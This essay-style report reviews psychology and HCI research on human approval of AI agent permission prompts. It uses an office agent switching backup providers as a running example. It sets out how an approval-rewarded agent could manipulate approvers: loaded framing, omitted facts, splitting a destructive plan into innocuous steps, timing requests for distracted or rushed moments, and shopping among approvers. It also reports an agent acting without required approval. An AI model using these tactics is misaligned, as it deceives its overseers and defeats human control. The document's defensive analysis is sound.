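Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether a reason has to contain any information to get people to agree to a request. Their experimenters approached 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. They gave no reason, an uninformative reason ("because I have to make copies") or an informative one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

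| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of complying when someone asks a favour and gives a reason. When the favour takes more effort, they start to consider the reason itself.

The evidence from this famous study is thin. Each cell of the table contains 15 to 25 people, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the numbers. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised compliance from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. For small favours alone, the difference was 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is only just statistically significant.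 The claim that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones rests on a 33-point difference between the two effects, with a standard error of 19, which is not statistically significant.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tried variations on the experiment and failed to reproduce the result in two studies, with 42 and 96 people. Her participants paid attention to the reason, complying less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a more modest claim than the popular one that the word "because" is enough to make people comply.

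An office agent could easily add an empty reason to every request, such as "because this is needed to complete the task". The photocopier study suggests that this might win approvals for small actions, but it isn't enough to predict how many.

### Preselected options and the easier button

The evidence on defaults is much firmer. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with more than 70,000 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies.

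Website consent banners provide a test outside the laboratory. European law generally requires a site to get a visitor's consent before tracking her with cookies, small files that identify her browser. The site earns money from tracking and designs the request, so it has much the same incentive as an approval-seeking agent.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen than elsewhere. More of them accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and preselected boxes had a large effect on their choices. Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party tracking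 if every box started empty and they had to tick one for each purpose. That figure probably understates how many people would accept tracking if asked directly, since ticking boxes takes effort and most visitors want to read the page.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 consent banners on popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they drew from European law. They then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although visitors could still refuse with another click or two. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page did not affect consent.

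Design can also push people towards refusal. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) showed six cookie banner designs to almost 4,000 people in France and found that highlighting the refusal button substantially changed their decisions. For a short time afterwards, people who had seen a slanted banner also responded differently to a neutral one. An approver's answer to a balanced prompt may therefore depend on loaded prompts she saw shortly before.

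Researchers use the term "dark patterns" for designs that mislead or pressure users in this way. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood that people would sign up for a suspicious service. Aggressive versions provoked a backlash, but the subtle ones often went unnoticed. A permission prompt would be a subtle dark pattern if users could accept by pressing Enter but could refuse only through a menu.

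### When a language model writes the request

Language models, the text-generating AI systems that underlie most current agents, can write a new request for each person and adapt it as the person replies, whereas a banner has the same wording for everyone.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers for financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. One adviser worked for the user's benefit. The second had a hidden objective and covertly steered people towards it. The third also had a hidden objective and could use a set of established psychological tactics. Participants rated the options, and the researchers checked whether participants ranked the option the adviser was secretly promoting above the one that was best for them.

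Compared with the neutral adviser, the adviser with only a hidden objective multiplied the odds of this mistake by 5.24 in financial decisions and 5.52 in emotional ones. The adviser that also used the tactics multiplied them by 7.96 and 5.71. If 20% of people would make the mistake with a neutral adviser (odds of one to four), multiplying the odds by 5.24 would raise the share to about 57%. The scenarios were hypothetical and the stakes low, so the effect might well be smaller for people spending their own money. Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that adding the tactics made the adviser more effective overall than the hidden objective alone.

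*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then learned more about it in one of three ways. Some chatted with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal but was not instructed to manipulate them, and was told not to deceive them or invent facts. The rest read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they all gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

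In the policy experiments, the researchers found at least one manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt or a false claim of urgency, in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other model. Yet the two models were about equally good at changing minds on policy, and both did better than the cards. They also got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not to donate money. In finance, both models got more people to reverse their view and to invest part of their bonus, again with no significant difference between them, though the manipulative model was better at strengthening views people already held. The health results were weaker and less consistent. The manipulative model changed more minds than the cards did, but the other model was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

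People were less likely to accept the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, and the correlations may not reflect the techniques' effects, since a model may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States.

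Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict whether it succeeds. This weakens the case for policing permission prompts by scanning them for pressure or flattery. The model without manipulation instructions most resembles an approval-seeking agent, which has a goal but no orders about how to reach it, and a scan would have flagged fewer than one in ten of its replies. Some of its success was presumably legitimate, because the study counted every change of mind, including those that came from good arguments. A scan would also have trouble distinguishing those from changes produced by manipulation.

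In both studies, the researchers gave the models their covert goals. The results show how much a model's words can influence people, but they do not show that a model rewarded for approvals would learn to influence people this way.

Approvers do not reliably notice manipulation. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people 11 conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted false authority, commercial bias, invasions of privacy and overconfidence. They often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement. Some people who recognised a manipulative reply still preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

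Handing the approval to another AI system may make matters worse. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) found that agents built on language models are typically much more sensitive than people to how a choice is laid out. Advanced reasoning models reduced this sensitivity, but at a substantial cost.

### Where wording matters less

Wording has the least effect on people who already know what they think. If Hippler and Schwarz are right, the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions comes from indifferent respondents, and Holleman's review also points to the strength of people's attitudes. A systems administrator who once spent a week restoring lost files would probably refuse a new backup provider however the agent phrased the question.

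High stakes may also make approvers more careful. Langer's empty reason did not make people more likely to grant large favours, although the numbers are small. But the approver has to see the stakes, and the backup contract looks to the office manager like a minor saving. Many of the actions that agents ask about look routine and fall outside the approver's interests.

Expertise protects people less than one might expect. The physicians in the lung cancer study were as susceptible to framing as their patients. In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless questionnaire to physicians and to people picked from the telephone directory. The researchers considered a signed request or an unsigned demand to be a normal covering letter. With a normal letter, 55% of the physicians returned the questionnaire, compared with 32% otherwise. Among the people from the directory, the figures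 were 20% and 37%. The evidence is weak because each group had only about twenty people, but it suggests that people who handle a lot of correspondence may respond to its familiar look. Someone who approves requests all day could do the same.

For the forbid and allow questions, at least, no neutral wording exists that would avoid these effects. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes that the two wordings are equally valid and that people with similar attitudes translate those attitudes differently into the available answers. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that asking several questions and combining the results was not an adequate solution. Even a prompt that offers "switch" and "stay" as equal choices has to put one of them first.

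Any wording the designer fixes in a template will bias the answers, but the company can estimate the bias by showing different versions to different approvers. If the designer instead leaves the wording to an agent that is rewarded for each approval, the bias will change from one request to the next, and the company will have no fixed wording to test.

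## What the request leaves out, and approval given one step at a time

A template can fix the wording of a request and still let the agent choose which facts to include. Omitting a fact changes what the approver is deciding about, which a change of framing does not. An office manager who reads only "save $400 a month?" could treat the lack of any stated drawbacks as a warning and ask what the new provider does worse. But she would first have to suspect that something was missing, and a harmless request can be just as short.

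### What products show when they ask

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, working mainly from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Fifteen of them ask for a person's approval while the agent is running. What the person sees varies a good deal:

| What the prompt shows | Examples |
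|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" and no context | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default |
| The exact command | Claude Code by default |
| The command and why it might be risky | Google's Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider permissions; Microsoft's Agent Framework, at checkpoints |
| The old and new text of a file | Claude Code for file edits, the programming agent Devin for code reviews |
| An outline of the plan | Devin |
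| A summary that expands on request | GitHub Copilot's agent mode, the code editor Cursor's administrator controls |

Wang and colleagues think a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing. An exact command helps only those who can read it, and even they may not learn enough. A programmer can tell from "rm -rf build" that the agent wants to delete a folder called "build", but not whether anyone still needs what is in it. If the agent has put its work into a script, the prompt may read "python tidy.py", which is exact but doesn't show what the script does.

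Approval prompts are most informative for file edits and whole plans. But most prompts in daily use are for single commands, and these typically show the user one line of text. The survey covers what products display, so it does not measure how often people approve something they would have refused with more information.

### A plan approved in pieces

The office agent could leave the shorter file history out of its prompt, or it could divide the change of provider into four requests:

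1. Open a trial account with a cheaper backup provider?
2. Copy the company's current files to it?
3. Run the nightly backup there from now on?
4. Cancel the old backup plan, which we no longer use?

The company can undo the first three steps. Approving the fourth, which sounds like tidying up, destroys eleven months of file versions, because the old provider erases its copies when the contract ends. Every prompt is true, but the agent never asks the office manager about the plan as a whole.

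Under the scoring used earlier, the agent's expected reward is 1 + 9p, where p is the probability that the switch goes through. If she approves each step 95% of the time, given that she approved the ones before, all four go through with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The expected reward is then 8.3, compared with 4.6 for one plain prompt and 7.3 for the loaded one. Splitting the plan has a higher expected reward than the plain prompt whenever she approves each step more than about 80% of the time. An agent that also earns a bonus for every approval collects it four times. These numbers are invented. Agents also have innocent reasons to split their work, since they act one step at a time and many products ask for approval before each command.

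Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use the term "cumulative authorisation failure" for cases where an action that is acceptable by itself completes something the user has forbidden. By contrast, a local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the request.

In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would break the user's rule only because of what the agent put in it several steps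 earlier. Even an accurate prompt cannot show this if it describes only the pending action. A full log contains the evidence, but the user has to connect the entries about the raw rows and the new file with the request on her screen and the restriction she set at the start.

### An experiment with four prompts

Hossain and colleagues built an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection for the approver. It quotes her original instruction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. A notice above the buttons states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. She judges whether that breaks her rule, and she can open the log entries behind the notice.

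The statement comes from a separate monitoring program that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent writes a file z′ using inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor gives the new file at least the combined ancestry of those inputs:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources recorded for a file z. Copying the invoice rows into a new file therefore does not hide where they came from.

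Eighty volunteers tested the interface by acting as approvers, with 20 assigned to each of four prompts. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
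| Those details, the original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People gave 176 approvals when shown the short description, 66 of them (38%) for unsafe requests. With the ledger, they gave 132 approvals, 29 of them (22%) for unsafe requests. About three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts, rather than from how the ledger organised them.

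It is much less certain that the reorganisation helped. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type, task length and trial order, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have made no difference. With the ledger, people also decided about five seconds faster and understood the requests slightly better, though the interval for the difference in understanding included zero. They found both fuller displays considerably more demanding than the short description.

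The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps: participants approved 7 out of 30 with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. The ledger might well fail on the four-step backup plan for the same reason. With only 30 decisions in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

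The sample weakens all the results, because the participants were unpaid and came from social media communities. The researchers also did not publish an analysis plan in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which is far more than most approvers would see at work. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and people approved at the same rates as in the study, then over 10,000 requests the ledger would stop about 31 more unsafe actions than the short description and block about 580 more legitimate ones. A hospital protecting patient records might accept that trade, but a programmer renaming files probably wouldn't. The approval rates would probably change too, because people who rarely see unsafe requests have less reason to look for them.

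Participants saw only correct statements of the consequences, so Hossain and colleagues have yet to test whether people notice when one is wrong. A confidently worded error could mislead an approver who has stopped reading the log. In a separate test without human approvers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Without its record of accumulated effects, it caught 16 of 80 cumulative violations; with the record, it caught 69. When the monitor blocked actions automatically, the unsafe actions of two small language models fell from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7 in 120 runs, and each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks.

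The unsafe requests in this study came from simulated attacks, not from a reward for approval. The experiment is good evidence that approvers miss what a prompt omits, but it does not show that a trained agent would learn to omit it.

### Small requests first

An agent that splits a plan into steps can get it approved even by a perfectly attentive person, because no single prompt shows the whole plan. Agreeing to an early step might also make the person more likely to agree to a later one for psychological reasons. Researchers call this the foot-in-the-door effect, after door-to-door selling.

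Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, telephoned housewives in California and asked some of them a few questions about their household soap. Three days later, they asked whether several men could spend two hours in the house listing the products in it. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those contacted for the first time. Another group had agreed to answer the questions but was never asked them, and 33% of that group accepted the visit. Clicking Allow resembles this case, because the approver agrees and the agent does the work. With 36 women in each group, the difference between 33% and 22% could easily be due to chance.

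No later study has found an effect as large as the original experiment's. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments and estimated a correlation of 0.17 between hearing a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree, those who hear the small request first would agree 17 percentage points more often, which would add 1.5 points to the office agent's expected reward. But the effect appeared only when the request served a prosocial cause, and a cheaper backup contract doesn't really serve one. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repetition of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

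Timing may even reverse the effect. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a new one make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. Three of the four combinations increased agreement. When the same person asked again immediately, people agreed less often than a control group that heard only the large request. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, also cite evidence that too short a delay can provoke resistance. An agent in the middle of a task is also the same requester asking again within seconds or minutes. The evidence on timing is mixed, since the meta-analysis found that the delay made no difference overall, but it gives little reason to expect a run of quick prompts to build agreement.

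The usual explanation of the effect is that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as someone who grants such requests. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski objects that people receive several requests a day and grant only some of them, so it is hard to see why one request should shape their self-image. His objection applies even more strongly to someone who has answered forty permission prompts in one morning.

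These experiments also concern favours, usually for strangers, whereas an approver generally wants the agent to finish its task. Practical pressure seems a more likely reason for her to keep agreeing. By the time the office agent asks to cancel the old backup plan, the files have moved and the company is paying for two providers. Refusing would leave the job half done, so the office manager has a reason to say yes that she did not have at the first prompt.

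### How a narrow yes becomes a broad one

Suppose the agent asks to cancel an unused newsletter subscription, and the office manager clicks "Always allow". If the system stores her answer as permission to cancel any subscription, the agent can later cancel the backup plan without asking, and the log will contain her approval even though she gave it for the newsletter.

Wang and colleagues found that remembering a user's approval in this way is the most common method products use to reduce the number of prompts. Each remembered approval adds to what the agent may do without asking, and most products make it easier to widen permissions during a session than to narrow them. Wang and colleagues call this expansion "scope creep", and they found no product that showed users how far permissions had expanded over a session. They trace the programming agent Replit's deletion of a live database in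 July 2025 to overly broad settings that let the agent change live systems during development work.

Some systems automatically turn a user's decision about one case into a general rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes Janus, in which an assistant does this. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that update their rules from a user's answers without letting her prevent or reverse the change.

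The original instruction can also be too broad. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which lets anyone who can edit the file direct the agent. "Fix this bug" is vague in a more ordinary way, because it does not specify what the agent may change.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, then asked it for a draft. It created the draft without requesting approval. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but they reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, and the user had asked for one. The same inference would matter more if an agent took "sort out our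 backups" as permission to end a contract.

Permissions can also outlast the task they were meant for. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when they reopened it, although an on-screen warning suggested otherwise. OpenAI's Codex has a setting, off by default, that lets a language model review actions in the user's place. Turning it on for one tool turns it on for every tool in that session.

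The way an agent is rewarded will affect how broad a permission it seeks. If the office agent earns a point for each approval, it does better with many narrow requests. If it only loses points for acting without approval, it does better with one broad request, such as "May I manage our software subscriptions?", which would cover the backup contract without mentioning it.

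## Asking when the approver is tired, busy or distracted

A fair and complete request can still reach the approver when she cannot judge it. Suppose the office agent sends a full account of both backup contracts at ten to six on a Friday. The office manager is halfway through an email to a supplier, her train leaves at quarter past six, and she has been making decisions since nine. Divided attention, hurry and tiredness could each affect her answer, but the evidence on divided attention is much better than that on tiredness.

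### Interrupting another task

Even simple tasks interfere with each other when people try to do them at the same time, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. The tasks may share limited mental capacity, or they may both need a mental operation that can serve only one task at a time. Most earlier research on interruptions measured the harm to the interrupted task. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measured how well people deal with the interruption itself.

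In the first experiment, researchers put 24 people in a brain scanner. The participants had already learned which browser extension permissions were safe and which were malicious, repeating a quiz until they got every one right. They then accepted or rejected a series of permission warnings, with about seven seconds for each. When they had to hold a seven-digit code in mind at the same time, they got 22.9% of the warnings wrong. When the warning appeared after they had recalled the code, they got 8.8% wrong, which was not significantly different from the 7.4% they got wrong with no code to remember. The scans showed less activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in retrieving stored facts, when the warning interrupted the memory task. People whose activity dropped more also tended to have a larger increase in errors.

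The second experiment took place online, with 856 people who thought they were helping to build an archive of videos. While they worked, each person saw one request from Google's Chrome browser for permission to remove unwanted software. It appeared at one of nine moments. The researchers had worked with Chrome's security engineers to identify five quieter moments, and for comparison they added four when people would be in the middle of something.

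| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24.5% |
| After a video | 43.8% |
| As the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| Moving to another website | 46.3% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During a video | 79.4% |
| While copying a confirmation code | 87.2% |

People who answered at the quieter moments also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which Jenkins and colleagues take as a sign that they were reading.

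Neither experiment shows that distracted people say yes more often. People in the scanner mistakenly rejected harmless permissions as well as accepting malicious ones, and the people in the table who ignored the message neither accepted nor dismissed it. If a permission prompt lapses when nobody answers it, an approval-seeking agent may even have a reason to wait until the approver is less busy. Suppose the office manager approves 40% of the prompts she answers, and ignores prompts as often as the people in the experiment did. She would approve about 31% of the prompts that appear while she waits for a page to load, and 5% of those that appear while she copies a code. Under the scoring used earlier, the agent's expected reward would be 3.8 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

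The incentive can reverse if the prompt blocks her work until she answers. Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017), in *Press accept to update now*, asked 87 students to memorise strings of nine letters and numbers. On nine of the 36 trials, a software update message appeared before they could write the string down, and they had to press one key to accept or another to decline. Later they saw the same messages in a questionnaire, with no time limit, and said whether they would normally accept each one and why. During the memory task they accepted 56% of the messages that named no sender, but in the questionnaire they said they would accept only 27% of them. A difference that large would add about 2.6 points to the office agent's expected reward.

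The effect depended on the message. Some messages imitated a real company but contained errors such as a misspelling. Students accepted 63% of these during the memory task and 55% in the questionnaire. They accepted 66% of genuine-looking messages during the task and 72% in the questionnaire. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even for messages without a sender, distraction may not explain the whole gap, because students always completed the questionnaire second, answered a hypothetical question in it and had to give a reason.

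Knowing what to look for may not help a distracted approver much. Williams and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more aware of scam techniques accepted fewer of the imitation messages in the questionnaire, but there was no significant relationship during the memory task.

### Too little time to read

Hurry and distraction often occur together, but they are different problems. In the scanner experiment, people had about seven seconds per warning in every condition, so a shorter time limit cannot explain why they made more mistakes while remembering a code. When they had no code to remember, they judged more than 92% of the warnings correctly in that time.

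Those warnings drew on a short list that people had just learned, but a backup contract takes longer to assess. Approvers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 39 seconds when they had a full log, so an office manager with ten seconds to spare will not get through a full log. But that experiment varied the information on the screen, not the time allowed, so it does not show how a deadline changes answers to the same prompt. The update study cannot isolate the effect of time either, because the questionnaire removed both the time pressure and the memory task.

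An agent could rush an approver by waiting to ask until just before a real deadline. If the new backup provider's introductory price ends at six on Friday, the agent could ask the office manager on Tuesday or at ten to six on Friday. The prompt would be equally accurate both times, but on Friday the office manager would not have time to consult the head of IT before the price went up.

### Whether a run of decisions wears people down

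*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier ones builds up. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the most famous evidence for it, an analysis of 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days of Israeli parole hearings. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonment and plans for rehabilitation.

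This comparison is fair only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for legal representation.

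Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that much of the drop in favourable rulings before a break could occur even if judges never tired. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to break on time will avoid starting a case that looks long, so the last cases before a break will mostly be short ones, which tend to end unfavourably. In Glöckner's simulation, 46% of the unfavourable cases would fit into the last five minutes of a session, but only 12% of the favourable ones. Favourable rulings would make up about 13% of the cases that fit, compared with 36% of all cases.

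He estimated that this artefact could explain a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points. The artefact doesn't easily explain why approval was so high at the start of the day, and the larger estimates assume that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examined 804 rulings in newer data from the same setting and found a smaller decline, with the approval rate falling from about 60% to about 30% over a session. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, but this did not account for the decline, and there was little sign that judges' time management was the main cause. The paper is not an independent check on the original study, because two of its four authors worked on both.

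Even if the decline is real, mental fatigue may not be the cause. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated rulings had drained the judges' mental resources, a version of ego depletion, the theory that self-control and choice use up a limited supply of mental energy. Glöckner cites a replication by Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. He calculates that the fall in the original parole study was 1.96 standard deviations, so depletion as weak as the laboratories found could explain hardly any of it.

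The largest of the recent field tests, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), also found no effect. It covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses who assess patients by telephone, compared with about 4,000 calls in an earlier study of Scottish helpline nurses, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019). Reviewers for Communications Psychology (2025) assessed Andersson and colleagues' plan before the journal decided whether to accept the study in principle, which left little room to fit the analysis to the results.

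However, *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports that fatigue led credit officers at a bank to make worse decisions about risk. Software assigned the officers' cases, so they could not have put the easy ones first.

Decision fatigue may affect people in some jobs, but the evidence for distraction is stronger. Jenkins and colleagues controlled when each message appeared, and moving it from the middle of a task to the end changed how people responded. A long day of permission prompts could still make an approver careless, even without tiring her, because people stop noticing what they see repeatedly.

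### When no is the easy answer

The parole judges became more likely to refuse as a session went on. A refusal kept the prisoner where he was and took less work. Written rulings averaged 47 words for refusals and 90 for approvals. Nearly half of the decisions counted as refusals only postponed the matter. If tired people choose the easiest option, an agent seeking approval is less likely to get it from a tired judge.

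In other settings, the easy answer is yes. Danziger and colleagues cite a study of German car buyers, who were more likely to accept the manufacturer's default options later in a long series of choices. Meier and colleagues cite research on voters, who were more likely to choose the status quo on questions further down the ballot.

The design of a permission prompt determines which answer is easier. If the office manager can approve the agent's request by pressing Enter but must explain a refusal, tiredness would make her more likely to approve. If she must write a reason for approving and the request otherwise expires, she would be more likely to let it expire when tired.

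### How an agent could find the right moment

To time a request deliberately, an agent would need some sign of what the approver is doing, and an office agent may already have several. The approver's calendar shows when she has five minutes between meetings, and her typing shows when she is in the middle of a sentence. Response times are even easier to collect because they are in the agent's own log. If she approves a sixty-word prompt after two seconds, she has not read it, and the agent can ask for something else at the same time the next day.

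In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe existing assistants that estimate a person's activity or mental state in order to offer help at a good moment. An agent could use the same estimates to identify when the person is least likely to read carefully.

An agent can learn to ask at these times without any concept of attention or fatigue. It could keep an average reward for each hour of the week, usually ask at the hour with the highest average, and occasionally try another. Suppose the office manager approves 40% of requests on Friday morning and 55% on Friday evening. The expected rewards are 4.6 and about 6.0, so the agent would gradually move its requests to the evening. After a hundred requests at each time, the difference in approval rates would typically be about twice its standard error. One office might take months to produce that many requests, but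 an agent working in a thousand offices could collect them in one Friday.

The averages would not show why requests succeed more often in the evening. The office manager may be rushing for her train, or she may set aside Friday evening to review the week's spending and read every request carefully. The agent earns the same reward in both cases. Requiring the agent to ask as soon as it needs permission would limit its choice of when to ask, but it could still delay the step that requires permission until the end of the day.

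These claims follow from how an approval-seeking agent learns. Researchers chose when to ask in the experiments above, so the results do not show that a trained agent would learn to exploit moments when the approver is tired, busy or distracted.

### Letting the task set the schedule

A designer can fix in advance which steps need a check, so that the agent doesn't choose when to ask. Zhou and colleagues treat the placement of checks as a problem of saving time. They watched eight people supervise commercial agents and found that they repeatedly checked the result, looked back through the steps for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step also takes time, and one participant would rather have done the task herself.

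A simplified example shows the trade-off. An agent performs twelve steps of one minute each and has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step. A check takes half a minute and catches every mistake made since the last check, and the agent then repeats those steps until they are right. With a check after every k steps, the expected time in minutes is

T(k) = (12 / k) · (k + 0.5) / 0.95ᵏ

In Zhou and colleagues' model, checking after every three steps is the fastest option, with an expected time of 16.3 minutes. The expected time is 18.9 minutes with a check after every step and 23.1 minutes with one check at the end. The model also accounts for the time people spend finding and correcting errors.

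They tested it with 48 people, who each supervised agents under the model's schedule and under a design that asked only at the end. The model's schedule reduced average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can save time, but the study did not test whether people gave better-informed consent. A schedule that minimises time also does not specially protect steps such as cancelling the old backup plan, where the company cannot redo the work if the office manager misses the mistake.

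The model schedules its checks around the agent's steps, so the third step may finish while the office manager is on the telephone. This is especially likely because people use agents to free themselves for other work. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* quotes Jenkins's advice to hold a warning until people are not busy. A system could do this by pausing at each checkpoint until she finishes her call, though this would cause some delay. But if the agent decides when she is free, it again controls the timing, so a separate program that is not rewarded for her approval should decide.

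## Choosing whom to ask, and asking again

A company can set the wording, contents and timing of a permission prompt and still let the agent decide who receives it. Several people may have the authority to approve a purchase, and some will say yes more readily than others. An agent rewarded for approvals does better by asking the people who are more likely to agree. If someone refuses, it can ask another person or ask the same one again.

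### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose five people may approve the change of backup provider. The head of IT would say yes with probability 0.1, the systems administrator 0.2, the accountant 0.3, the office manager 0.4 and the sales director 0.8. The agent could pick one of them at random, always pick the sales director, or ask each in turn until someone agrees. Asking in turn fails only if all five refuse. If their answers are independent, its chance of success is

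1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

| Whom the agent asks | Chance of a yes | Expected reward (1 + 9p) |
|---|---|---|
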